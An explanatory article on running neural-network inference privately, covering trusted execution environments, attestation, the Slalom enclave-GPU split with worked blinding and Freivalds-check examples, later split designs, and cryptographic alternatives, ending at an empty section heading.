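# Secure deep learning: running neural network inference in trusted hardware and software

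## What ordinary inference exposes and what secure inference adds

Secure deep learning means running a neural network on a computer whose operator cannot read the user's data or the model, or change the computation unnoticed, and letting the user check this remotely. The computation is inference, in which a trained network takes an input, such as a chat message, and produces an output. A model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training, and its architecture, which is the order and layout of its mathematical operations. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. Very few people can run such a model at home, so most send their data to someone else's machine.

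Companies have for years used disk encryption to protect data at rest and TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, to protect data in transit. Neither protects data in use. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that once a model starts to process a prompt, the prompt sits in memory as plaintext.

Confidential computing is the main attempt to close this gap. It runs the computation in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated region that the operating system and the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. Intel put an early version, SGX, into PC processors in 2015, and Nvidia added a comparable mode to its H100 data-centre GPU in 2022. According to *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft, Meta and Google are among the companies now deploying inference on such hardware. In November 2026 OpenAI began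 a closed test of Private Inference with a small group of companies, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*, 2026).

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that most inference still runs without confidential computing and attributes this to the added latency, roughly 10 to 20%. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% had confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting or testing it. The survey counted workloads of every kind, so its figures are compatible with the claim in *CloakLM*.

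### One request through an ordinary service

Suppose a user asks a chat service about a medical diagnosis. The app encrypts the message with TLS, so the owner of the Wi-Fi network and the internet provider see only the ciphertext and its size, timing and destination address. This encryption ends at the service's front end. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes two servers that need the unencrypted text. An API server turns the prompt into tokens, the short numbered fragments of text that a language model processes, and handles most of the request's logic. An inference server then runs the model on GPUs or similar accelerators.

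The service's own engineers can read the message in either server's memory if they have administrator rights, and so can an intruder who obtains those rights. If the service rents its machines, the cloud company can too, because it controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Forough and colleagues point out that a provider with hypervisor access can read both the weights and the user's text in plaintext, whatever protections the application has.

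Plaintext also stays in memory after it is used. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, put a random marker into each prompt, ran the prompt through the open-source inference engine llama.cpp, and searched the engine's memory. They found 13 or 14 readable copies of every prompt. After twelve successive users, they could still recover prompts from eleven of them. Ordinary code left these copies when it parsed the request, filled in the chat template, and grew a text buffer and abandoned the old one. A patch that wiped some of these structures cut the copies from 110 to 78, but prompts from the same number of users could still be recovered. The experiment tested software for personal computers, so the counts do not carry over to a commercial cloud service, but server software that handles text in the same way will leave the same kind of copies.

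The tokens travel from CPU memory to the GPU over the PCIe link, as the weights did when the service started. Jain and colleagues describe this traffic as unencrypted and cite an attack called Hermes that reconstructed a neural network without loss from PCIe packets alone. The attack requires someone in the data centre with a snooping device.

The weights stay in GPU memory in plaintext for as long as the service runs. The prompt is there too, in the form of activations, the intermediate values of the computation. Jain and colleagues add attackers who need no physical access, either another customer's machine that reaches GPU memory through modified drivers or another customer's GPU on the same high-speed interconnect. Such an attacker gets only raw bytes, but can infer the layers and the shapes of the matrices because serving software lays out weights in large contiguous blocks and reads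 them in a predictable order. The answer then travels back along the same path, readable at each stop until TLS encrypts it again before it is sent to the phone.

It is hard to say how often anyone looks at exposed prompts. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a test in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. The test revealed a breach or misuse, and OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them.

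### Three parties with different secrets

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes three parties. The model owner, usually the organisation that trained the model, wants to keep the weights and architecture secret from everyone else. The data owner, usually the user, wants the same for the inputs and outputs. The service provider, which supplies the computers, wants to host the service and assure the other two that it cannot see their secrets. If it can demonstrate this, it has a selling point for customers such as banks and hospitals.

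The model owner and the service provider may be the same company, as when a laboratory runs its model in its own data centre. The user then has one company to worry about. If the laboratory rents servers from a cloud company, the user has two companies to worry about, and the laboratory has to worry about the cloud company gaining access to its weights.

If the model owner gives the model to the user, the prompts stay private but the user can see the weights. Sending prompts to the model owner instead protects the weights but exposes the prompts. *SpliTEE* (2026), a design for private language-model inference, therefore treats remote hosting as an easy way to keep the weights secret from the user, and focuses on hiding the prompt from the host.

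Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, and secure multi-party computation achieves a similar result by splitting the data among several computers. Forough and colleagues put the slowdown of these methods at 100 to 10,000 times, so a reply that now takes five seconds would take between eight minutes and fourteen hours. An interactive service therefore has to hold the weights and the prompt unencrypted together somewhere, and the practical question is how small and how well guarded that place can be.

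### Confidentiality and integrity

Confidentiality means that no unauthorised party can read the data. Integrity means that no unauthorised party can alter the data or the program without detection, so the output is what the stated program computes from the stated input. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body that promotes the technology, requires a trusted execution environment (TEE) to provide some assurance of data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity (*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing*, 2022).

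A system can have confidentiality without integrity. A server that computes on homomorphically encrypted prompts cannot read them, but it could still run a cheaper network than the one the user paid for, and the user would decrypt a fluent answer from the wrong model. The Consortium also notes that homomorphic encryption by itself does not ensure that the server performed the correct operations.

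Some methods protect the integrity of inference but not the confidentiality of prompts. *IMMACULATE* (2026) is a method for auditing a provider that cheats on at least a tenth of queries to save money, either by substituting a smaller model or by running the advertised one in lower-precision arithmetic. The auditor doesn't learn the model's parameters, but the provider still reads every prompt. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic certificate that a computation took place as stated, can show which model produced an output, but generating one slows inference by several orders of magnitude, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

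This kind of cheating is hard to detect from outside. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested several ways for a customer to detect a swapped model through the provider's interface. Lower-precision versions were hard to tell from the original, and swapping the model only on random requests greatly weakened the statistical tests. The paper concludes that no software method works reliably against a determined provider, and that TEEs could prove which model ran if providers adopted them.

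Integrity in this sense does not guarantee that the model's answers are true. If the model outputs that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a perfectly secure system will deliver that wrong answer privately and unaltered.

### How a trusted execution environment works

There are two main kinds of trusted execution environment (TEE). An enclave, as in Intel SGX, protects one program. A confidential virtual machine, as in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Developers prefer confidential virtual machines because existing software runs in them unchanged. However, a confidential virtual machine has a larger trusted computing base than an enclave, meaning more hardware and software must work correctly for the protection to hold. In an ordinary cloud service, the trusted computing base includes the hypervisor and the host operating system.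 A TEE removes both, leaving the processor, its firmware and whatever runs inside the boundary. Inference also needs the accelerator inside the boundary, which GPU confidential computing provides.

The first protection is isolation, in which the processor blocks every other program, including the operating system's kernel, from the TEE's memory. It also switches off breakpoints, traces and performance counters, since a debugger that could pause and inspect a program would break that isolation.

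Main memory sits on separate chips, where someone could read it directly, so the processor encrypts what it stores there. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes how the processor reads data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to that workload, the program works on the plaintext inside the TEE, and the processor encrypts the result before writing it back. The key stays in the hardware, so an administrator who copies the machine's memory gets ciphertext.

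None of this helps a user who cannot tell whether the TEE exists or what is running in it. At launch the hardware therefore computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the loaded software. This short fingerprint changes completely if even one byte of the software changes. To prove the measurement to an outsider, the hardware produces an attestation, a signed report that contains it. In the version that the Confidential Computing Consortium sets out, the user's software first sends a fresh random number, the challenge, and the hardware signs it together with the measurement. The user's software then checks the signature, confirms that the report contains its own challenge and so is not an old recording, and compares the measurement with a value it already trusts. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the processor's manufacturer. Attestation relies on this root of trust and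 cannot verify it.

No one sends the TEE a secret until the attestation check succeeds. The program image is unencrypted when it loads, so the host could see any password or key inside it. Instead, the TEE generates a fresh pair of keys, keeps the private one and places the public one in the attestation report. Only this TEE can decrypt what the user encrypts with that public key. Without the key, as ANSSI notes, a report shows only that a genuine TEE exists somewhere, and an attacker could capture the report and replay it from an unprotected machine. A model owner can also withhold the key to its weights until the check succeeds.

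Suppose a hospital's client program has stored the approved measurement of an inference server, a hash that begins 9f3a. The server then sends a report with a hash that begins c41e. The signature is valid because the chip is genuine, and the challenge matches, but the client closes the connection before encrypting any patient records. Someone at the provider may have added a line that copies every prompt to a log file, or may only have fixed a spelling mistake in an error message. The client can't tell which from the hash, so the provider has to publish the new version and give outsiders a reason to approve it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the published source code and confirm that it produces exactly the program the provider runs. Some providers also enter approved measurements in a transparency log, a public list that allows additions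 but no deletions, so that there is a record if someone quietly substitutes a different program.

Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, built a chat protocol that runs all inference inside an enclave on an Nvidia H100. The client and the enclave agree on a temporary shared key, the enclave attests that it is a genuine H100 in confidential mode, and the two then exchange encrypted, signed and numbered messages. With a sufficiently large model, the added delay was negligible.

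ANSSI points out that in commercial deployments the host can add memory pages after launch that the initial measurement does not cover, so each piece of code has to verify the next before running it. In October 2025 the agency judged that no cloud provider's confidential virtual machines let a customer audit this whole chain, often because the provider supplies the first firmware without disclosing its code. If the protected program passes data to the provider's database or key service, the customer must again trust the provider.

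### What changes against the ordinary pipeline

| | Ordinary inference | Inference in a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted with plaintext | Service staff, cloud operator, hypervisor, host operating system | Chip maker, firmware, the code inside the boundary |
| Open to checking from outside | The server's identity, through its TLS certificate | Also the type and state of the chip and the hash of the loaded software |
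| Debugging | Engineers can pause a program or dump its memory | The hardware disables both |
| Logging | The provider can record any request | Only the attested code can write data out |
| Profiling | Performance counters show where time goes | Counters are off or restricted |
| Speed | Baseline | Some loss; Jain and colleagues cite about 10 to 20% more latency |

Most of the losses fall on the provider's engineers, who cannot look at a customer's unusual prompt even when it crashes a server. ANSSI adds that customers may also lose remote administration if they keep the cloud company's management software out of their machines.

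Providers also use logs to catch abuse. OpenAI plans to sell Private Inference alongside a separate function, Private Safety Processing, that screens requests for signs of misuse without OpenAI keeping the customer's data. Anthropic has suggested that the trusted code could require a signature from a safety classifier, a program that looks for dangerous requests, before it runs the model. Both ideas replace later inspection with an automatic check at the time of the request, so if the classifier misses a form of abuse, the provider has little to investigate.

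### What a TEE does not promise

A threat model states which attackers, with which powers, a design should resist. ANSSI lists four attackers for confidential computing: another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or a member of its supply chain. TEEs exist to protect against the administrator. No one includes the manufacturer in their threat model, because it holds the root of trust.

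Sources disagree about whether confidential computing protects against physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium says it addresses simple ones, such as listening on a memory bus, but not long, invasive attacks on the chip itself. ANSSI points out that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their own security targets. It advises customers not to rely on confidential computing against a hostile provider that mounts targeted, active attacks, though it still recommends the technology as an additional layer. Given the published breaks that ANSSI lists, its advice is the safer guide for anyone facing a determined attacker. The protection is much more useful to a customer worried about a curious employee or careless logging.

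TEEs do not guarantee availability. The operator can switch off the machine or refuse to start it, and the Consortium excludes denial of service from the threat model.

Encrypted data can also leak through side channels such as timing, traffic size, power use or patterns of memory access. Lee and colleagues describe a leak in the tokenizer, the program that splits a prompt into tokens by looking up word fragments in tables. The tables are encrypted, but the host can see which memory addresses the program accesses. An attacker who knows the tables' layout can retrace the lookups and recover the text. The attack, TDXRay, reconstructed prompts from an Intel TDX machine with over 90% similarity to the originals.

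Customers are also exposed to bugs in the software inside the boundary. NEAR AI, a provider that sells TEE-protected inference, served models with an open-source program called SGLang. According to Miller, SGLang had an administrative route that could run incoming data as code, and NEAR AI had never set a password on it. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker reached the route through a second bug, in the company's own proxy, and ran malicious code. The TEE worked as designed, since a program's hash is valid even if the program has a vulnerability. Volunteer reviewers had noticed the missing password in August but overlooked the other flaws that the attack relied on.

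Phala, one of the three providers that OpenRouter dropped, also sold only TEE-based inference. Its breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

Finally, the answer leaves the TEE. Customers of the reseller Venice receive answers encrypted to a key that is sent outside the encrypted part of the request, and Miller reports that a Venice insider could replace that key and read the answers. Even when only the customer can read an answer, it reveals something about the model. Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022), in *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, describe model stealing, in which an attacker sends many ordinary queries and trains a copy on the responses. The danger is greater for small models. *SpliTEE* treats these attacks as out of scope, and a TEE cannot prevent them because each query is a legitimate request from a paying user.

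## Slalom, an enclave that hands its matrix products to an untrusted GPU

In 2018 a neural network could run inside a trusted execution environment only on a CPU, usually in an Intel SGX enclave, because GPUs had no protected mode. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, measured MobileNet, a small image classifier designed for phones, at 16 images a second in an enclave on a desktop processor and 900 a second on an unprotected Nvidia graphics card. They put the general speed gap at 50 times or more. The GPU drew 85 watts to the processor's 30, but still did at least 18 times as much work per joule.

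Limited memory slowed inference further. SGX processors of that time set aside only 128 MB of protected memory, while VGG16, a larger image classifier, has 138 million weights that take up about 550 MB. An enclave that needs more than the protected memory has to keep moving encrypted blocks out to ordinary memory and back, which is slow. With up to four threads, MobileNet ran less than 1.5 times faster and VGG16 no faster, presumably because each thread needed its own memory.

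In Tramèr and Boneh's Slalom, the enclave gives the GPU the matrix multiplications, which make up nearly all of the computation, and does the rest itself. It disguises the data before sending it and checks every result, so the user does not have to trust the GPU or whoever controls it.

### The alternative of keeping everything inside

In the same year, Hynes, Cheng and Song (2018) took the opposite approach in *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data*. Their system, Myelin, runs the whole network in the enclave, with code meant to be small and fast enough to make this practical. They designed it mainly to train a model on data pooled from several owners, such as hospitals that may not show each other their records, but it also runs inference.

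Ordinary machine-learning software does not work in an enclave. A post about Myelin by TVM, an open-source compiler project for neural networks, explains that code in an enclave cannot call the operating system, so it cannot start threads or read files. Libraries such as PyTorch do both. TVM's compiler avoids this problem by turning a model into a small library that contains only the operations the model uses. Myelin adds a support program of about 1,500 lines. Hynes and colleagues estimate that the alternative, a general numerical library with enough of an operating system to run it, would require the user to trust more than 100,000 lines.

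Myelin also deals with a side channel. Matrix products take the same steps whatever the numbers are, but some operations, such as picking the largest of several values, can take longer for some inputs than for others. Myelin replaces these with versions whose steps do not depend on the data.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, Myelin classified 521 images a second with VGG9, a nine-layer network, and 476 with the deeper ResNet-32. Each training pass through the data took 9% longer in the enclave than without protection for VGG9, and 5% longer for ResNet-32. The slides of a talk by Hynes, Cheng and Song, *Fast & Faster Privacy-Preserving ML in Secure Hardware Enclaves*, give a larger slowdown for VGG9, 22%, with 21.3 images a second in the enclave against 27.2 outside it. By either measure, the enclave was only a little slower than the same CPU outside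 it. Hynes, Cheng and Song acknowledged in the talk that the CPU itself was still too slow, taking half a day to train a ResNet.

### Which layers leave the enclave

A neural network alternates linear and non-linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights W to give y = xW. Convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across an image, are also linear because they are equivalent to matrix products. A non-linear layer applies a simple function to each number separately. The most common such function in image classifiers, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

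Slalom sends the linear layers to the GPU and computes the non-linear ones in the enclave. On a single CPU thread, VGG16 spends only about 1.5% of its computation on non-linear layers, so the enclave can run them with little slowdown. Slalom also has no good way to delegate them, because it hides data by adding a random mask to the input and removing the mask's effect from the output. This works only if a layer's output for a sum equals the sum of its outputs for each part. Suppose the true input to a ReLU is −3 and the mask is 10. The GPU would receive 7 and return 7. The enclave would then subtract 10, the ReLU of the mask, and get −3, but the correct answer is 0.

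For each linear layer, the enclave masks the input and passes it to the GPU, which multiplies it by the weights. The enclave then unmasks the result, checks it, applies the non-linear function, and starts on the next layer. Running VGG16 on one image this way moves more than 50 MB between the enclave and the GPU, so the scheme makes sense only when both are in the same machine.

### Step one: whole numbers that wrap around

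The mask and the check both need exact arithmetic, but neural networks normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results. Slalom first multiplies every input and weight by 256 and rounds to the nearest whole number, so a weight of 0.7 becomes 179. Multiplying two such numbers applies the factor of 256 twice, so after each layer the program divides by 256 and rounds again.

All arithmetic then takes place in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, where any result of p or more is replaced by its remainder after division by p. Slalom uses p = 2²⁴ − 3, or 16,777,213. This is larger than any value that arises in the networks tested, so taking remainders never changes a correct result. It is also just small enough for a single-precision number to hold every value in the field exactly.

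Rounding slightly reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard test of classifying photographs into a thousand categories, VGG16's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 70.6%, MobileNet's from 70.7% to 70.5%, and ResNet-50's from 76.9% to 76.4%.

We can work through the other two steps by hand using a much smaller prime, 97. Let the input be x = (5, 6), and let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The correct output is y = (5×1 + 6×3, 5×2 + 6×4) = (23, 34).

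### Step two: Freivalds' check

The enclave checks the GPU's answer y for the product xW without redoing the multiplication, using a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. It draws a secret list of random numbers s and compares y·s with x·(Ws), where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If y equals xW, the two sides are the same sum computed in a different order, so a correct answer always passes.

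In the example, let s = (7, 9). Then Ws = (1×7 + 2×9, 3×7 + 4×9) = (25, 57). If the GPU returns the true output (23, 34), the left side is 23×7 + 34×9 = 467 and the right side is 5×25 + 6×57 = 467, so both are 79 modulo 97. If the GPU returns (24, 34), the left side becomes 474, which is 86 modulo 97, and the enclave stops because the two sides differ.

A false answer passes only if its error multiplied by s is zero. The error here is (1, 0), so it would have passed only if the first entry of s had been 0, a 1 in 97 chance. More generally, for any position where the answer is wrong, once the other entries of s are fixed, at most one value of the entry in that position makes the total zero. If the enclave draws each entry from a set S containing |S| values, the chance of missing an error is therefore at most 1/|S|. Running the check k times with fresh random numbers lowers this bound to 1/|S|ᵏ.

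The bound depends on s staying secret. Someone who knew that s was (7, 9) could add 9 to the first number and subtract 7 from the second, and the false answer (32, 27) would also give 467. The enclave keeps s hidden from everyone outside, so Slalom can reuse it across layers. Over n layers, the chance of missing an error grows by at most a factor of n.

Slalom draws the entries of s from the integers between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹, about a million values, and checks every layer twice, so a wrong result has roughly a one in a trillion chance of passing at each layer. Over a 50-layer network, a tampering operator has at most about a one in 22 billion chance of getting a wrong result past the enclave. A single check with a trillion possible values per entry would be as strong in theory, but its products could exceed the range of integers that double-precision arithmetic represents exactly.

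The weights do not change between requests, so the enclave can compute Ws once, when it loads the model. After that, a check takes one multiplication for each number in x and one for each number in y. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs takes nearly 17 million multiplications to compute and 8,192 to check. The enclave has to keep only s and the lists Ws, not the weights, which for VGG16 cuts its memory needs from 550 MB to 36 MB, well inside the SGX limit.

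### Step three: blinding

In the scheme so far, the GPU still receives the user's data. To hide it, the enclave adds a list r of random field elements to x and sends x + r. Each entry of r is equally likely to take any value in the field, so each entry of x + r is too, whatever x was, and the operator learns nothing about x from the sum. Cryptographers call this a one-time pad. Slalom generates r from a short random seed with a standard cipher, so the secrecy also depends on that cipher.

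Because the layer is linear, (x + r)W = xW + rW. The enclave computes rW in advance and subtracts it from the GPU's result. With r = (90, 3), the GPU receives (95, 9) and returns (95×1 + 9×3, 95×2 + 9×4) = (122, 226), which is (25, 32) modulo 97. The precomputed rW is (99, 192), or (2, 95) modulo 97. Subtracting gives (23, −63), which is (23, 34) modulo 97. The enclave has now recovered xW and runs Freivalds' check on it.

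The enclave can safely use each r only once. If it used (90, 3) again for the input (5, 7), the GPU would receive (95, 10). Anyone who kept both messages could subtract them and learn that the two inputs had the same first number and that the second had increased by one. Slalom therefore needs a new r and a new rW for every layer of every input. It can regenerate r from the seed, but it has to store the rW values, which it encrypts and keeps outside the enclave. VGG16 requires about 13.6 million of these values per image.

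### How much faster it was

Tramèr and Boneh compared Slalom's throughput with that of an enclave running the same network by itself on the same desktop processor.

| Network | Gain with checking only | Gain with checking and blinding |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3× | 10.7× |
| MobileNet, modified | 6.4× | 4.1× |
| ResNet, 18 to 152 layers | 6.6× to 14.4× | 4.4× to 9.0× |

These figures are the basis for the paper's headline claim of 6 to 20 times the throughput with verification, and 4 to 11 times with privacy as well. The MobileNet gains are slightly overstated because they come from a modified version, which drops a non-linear step in the middle of each convolution so that the enclave can check the two halves together. The standard version gained only 3.6 times with checking. MobileNet was designed to minimize the arithmetic in each layer, and a check takes at least two multiplications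 for every number that goes in or out, so Slalom had less to save. The private ResNet runs used a preliminary program that performed all the right operations but lacked properly constructed rW values, so they show the speed of a private system but were not actually private.

Most of Slalom's benefit comes from its method of checking the GPU's results, rather than from working around SGX's small memory, which affects VGG16 the most. Tramèr and Boneh tested this by running everything again on the same processor outside the enclave mode. Checking still gave speedups of up to 19.5 times for VGG16 and 8.9 times for MobileNet.

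With checking and blinding, Slalom ran VGG16 at about a fifth of the unprotected GPU's speed at best. The GPU accounted for no more than a tenth of Slalom's running time, and the enclave's checking, blinding and unblinding took up the rest. Even an infinitely fast GPU would therefore have raised throughput by only about 11%.

Hynes and colleagues thought splitting the work with a GPU was hardly worth it. They reported that Myelin, without a GPU, processed 35.1 MobileNet images a second against Slalom's 35.7, because it used many threads and spent no time moving data between chips. But Myelin ran on a server processor and Slalom on a desktop one. The Slalom figure also probably came from an early draft of Tramèr and Boneh's paper, since the final version implies about 58 images a second for standard MobileNet with checking. Slalom does worst on MobileNet, and it would very likely have been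 faster than Myelin on a network like VGG16.

### Where the method stops working

Slalom does not hide the weights W from the server, since the GPU needs them to compute the matrix products. This does no harm when the company that runs the servers also owns the model, which is the case Tramèr and Boneh had in mind. But Slalom is unsuitable for a model owner who rents machines from a cloud company and wants to keep the weights from that company. Myelin is slow, but it keeps both the weights and the data in the enclave.

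Blinding moves work to an earlier time without reducing it. To prepare rW, the enclave has to multiply r by the weights itself, which takes as much arithmetic as multiplying x by the weights. The right-hand column of the table shows gains only for the work done after a request arrives. A server that is idle at night can prepare its masks then and answer quickly when requests come in the morning, but one that is busy all day would run out of masks and fall back to the enclave's own speed. Checking doesn't have this problem, because the enclave can reuse one Ws for every request.

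The third limit has mattered most since 2018, because it concerns language models. These use attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The model first multiplies the prompt by fixed weights to get three matrices, the queries Q, the keys K and the values V. Slalom can handle these multiplications. The model then computes softmax(QᵀK/√d)Vᵀ, where d is the length of each key and softmax is a non-linear function that turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one.

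Both matrices in the product QᵀK come from the user's prompt. If the enclave hides them with masks R and T, the GPU returns (Q + R)ᵀ(K + T), which equals QᵀK + QᵀT + RᵀK + RᵀT. The enclave can compute the last term in advance. The two middle terms depend on the prompt, so it would have to compute them while the user waits, and together they take twice as much work as computing QᵀK directly.

Attention also produces a lot of data, because the score matrix has one entry for every pair of tokens. A prompt of 6,000 tokens produces 36 million scores in each of the many parallel copies of attention in each layer. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied a Slalom-style split to the attention layers of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. As prompts grew from 1,000 to 6,000 tokens, moving the score matrices between the chips and computing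 softmax in the trusted one took a growing share of the time. The non-linear part had taken negligible time for VGG16, but here it took a large share.

### Later split designs

VeriAttn, by Chen and colleagues, solves the problem for integrity but hides nothing from the GPU's operator. It lets the GPU do all of attention, including softmax, while a confidential virtual machine checks the matrix products and the exponentials inside softmax. With 6,000-token prompts, it produced the first token of the answer 2.6 to 3.4 times faster than a Slalom-style split. For answers of 10,000 tokens, it took a fifth to a quarter of the split's time per token in most cases.

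*SpliTEE* instead protects the prompt without checking the GPU's work, assuming a provider that is curious but computes honestly. It replaces Slalom's one-time pad with noise in an amount set by differential privacy, a mathematical definition of how much an observer can learn from noisy data. The trusted side removes the effect of the noise afterwards. The model can therefore stay in floating-point arithmetic, which avoids the loss of accuracy from rounding. An attack trained on unmasked intermediate values reconstructed prompts with almost 80% accuracy, but with the noise in place it did no significantly better than guessing common tokens. On two models with 3 and 4 billion weights, the system was at most 43% faster than a version of Slalom adapted to language models. It was nearly twice as fast as running everything in an Intel TDX machine, a much smaller speedup than Slalom achieved on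 VGG16.

Other designs try to protect the weights as well, usually because the model runs on hardware its owner does not control. Soter multiplies the weights by a secret number before giving them to the GPU, then undoes the multiplication inside the TEE. *Protecting Deep Learning Models on Cloud Platforms with Trusted Execution Environments* (Shanker, 2025) describes MazeNet, which cuts a network into pieces and pads them with synthetic neurons and layers so that the cloud company cannot tell which parts are real. MazeNet also runs the non-linear layers outside the TEE, and Shanker reports 30 times the throughput and a fifth of the latency. Some designs keep only a few sensitive layers in the TEE, but *Amulet* (2025) warns that the exposed layers still hold some of what the model learned.

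These schemes depend on the mask as well as the chip for their security. Slalom's blinding has been proved secure. TwinShield, which extends the split to attention, protects that part with secret scaling factors and shuffled positions, and according to *SpliTEE* no one has proved that this combination is secure. Several later systems save time by building their masks or hidden test inputs from a small stock of secret material that they reuse. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes attacks that exploit this reuse, a long-known mistake in cryptography. The attacks broke the confidentiality of one such system and the integrity checks of others, even assuming that the TEE itself worked perfectly. Slalom was not among the systems attacked, and it uses each blinding mask only once, but the work of preparing all those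 masks is what led later designers to reuse secret material.

GPUs with built-in protection have since removed much of the reason to split the work. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 reduces throughput by only 4 to 8%. Chen and colleagues still see a use for splitting on the many GPUs without such a mode, especially in small data centres run by third parties.

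### Inference with cryptography alone

Slalom needs a trusted chip for a small part of its work, while homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation need none. Tramèr and Boneh compared their enclave with the best systems that need no trusted hardware. Gazelle, which hides the user's input, took 3.5 seconds and 300 MB of communication to classify one CIFAR-10 image with an eight-layer network, while a plain enclave classified 450 such images a second. SafetyNets, which proves that the server computed correctly but hides nothing, ran a four-layer network on about 13 inputs a second, compared with more than 3,500 in the enclave. Hynes and colleagues found a wider gap, with Gazelle classifying 0.08 images a second and Myelin 1,111, though their figure for Gazelle probably includes its preparation time.

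The newest systems run language models, which were out of reach in 2018. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a compiler that spreads homomorphic encryption over several GPUs. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), the server generates text that it cannot read. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security methods for hosted models, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) both collect earlier timings for multi-party computation.

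| Task | Method | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, one pass | Homomorphic encryption | 15.0 s on one H100, 4.9 s on eight | You and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B reads a prompt with 128 private tokens | Homomorphic encryption | 94.5 s on one H100, 25.3 s on eight | You and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small writes one token | Homomorphic encryption | 544 s on one H100, after 4,630 s to read the prompt | Kanpak and Unat |
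| Llama 7B writes one token (PUMA) | Multi-party computation, three parties | About 5 minutes | *From Models to Services* |
| Llama 7B writes one token (BumbleBee) | Multi-party computation, two parties, on CPUs | About 8 minutes | *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* |

Homomorphic encryption is slow partly because each multiplication uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity for further multiplications. When the capacity runs out, the server has to restore it with an operation called a bootstrap, which takes 0.37 seconds on an H100. Kanpak and Unat cut the number of bootstraps for one GPT-2 token from 11,751 to 1,072, but the remaining ones still take about 395 of the 544 seconds. Non-linear layers are difficult here, as they were for Slalom. The encryption supports only addition and multiplication, so every non-linear function has to be approximated by a polynomial.

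The two homomorphic systems' times differ partly because the systems do different jobs. The system by You et al. stops once the model has read the prompt. To get a whole answer, the user's computer would have to repeatedly decrypt the result, choose the next token, encrypt it and send it back. Kanpak and Unat calculate that this would keep the user online for 4.7 hours to get 16 tokens from GPT-2 small, which has fewer than 130 million weights. In their own system, the server chooses each token under encryption, and because the choice stays hidden from it, it has to process the entire vocabulary every time.

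*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses multi-party computation, with masking that closely resembles Slalom's blinding. Two servers each hold a random-looking share of every number. For each non-linear operation, they reveal the number plus a random mask that neither knows in full, then use keys prepared in advance to compute shares of the correct result. As in Slalom, each mask and key is used only once. *FuseFSS* runs 1.24 to 1.5 times faster than the previous best system of this type on BERT and GPT-style models. Its security argument assumes that the two servers follow the protocol and never pool what they know, and that someone prepares the masks and keys honestly, as the enclave does in Slalom. Multi-party methods also send a lot of data, about 285 GB for a system called Iron and 60 GB for its successor BOLT.

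Progress has nevertheless been quick. THOR, a 2025 system, took 602 seconds to run an encrypted pass through BERT-Base on one A100 GPU, while You and colleagues need 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU. Chen and colleagues found that a recent zero-knowledge system for proving correct computation, the task that SafetyNets took on, was about a hundred times slower than VeriAttn.

Trusted hardware has improved even faster than cryptography. In 2018, cryptography was hundreds to thousands of times slower than an enclave, and the enclave was 50 times slower than a GPU. Now that the protected machine can include the GPU, the comparison is with nearly the GPU's full speed. At five minutes per token, cryptographic inference is 9,000 times slower than a service that writes 30 tokens a second, a slowdown near the top of the range that Forough and colleagues gave for such methods. Cryptography is more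 practical for tasks that need only one pass through a small model. A hospital could use it to sort 300 short notes with BERT-Base on a single H100 in about an hour and a quarter, without trusting the cloud company or any chip maker to keep the notes secret.

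## How NVIDIA's confidential GPUs extend protection to the accelerator

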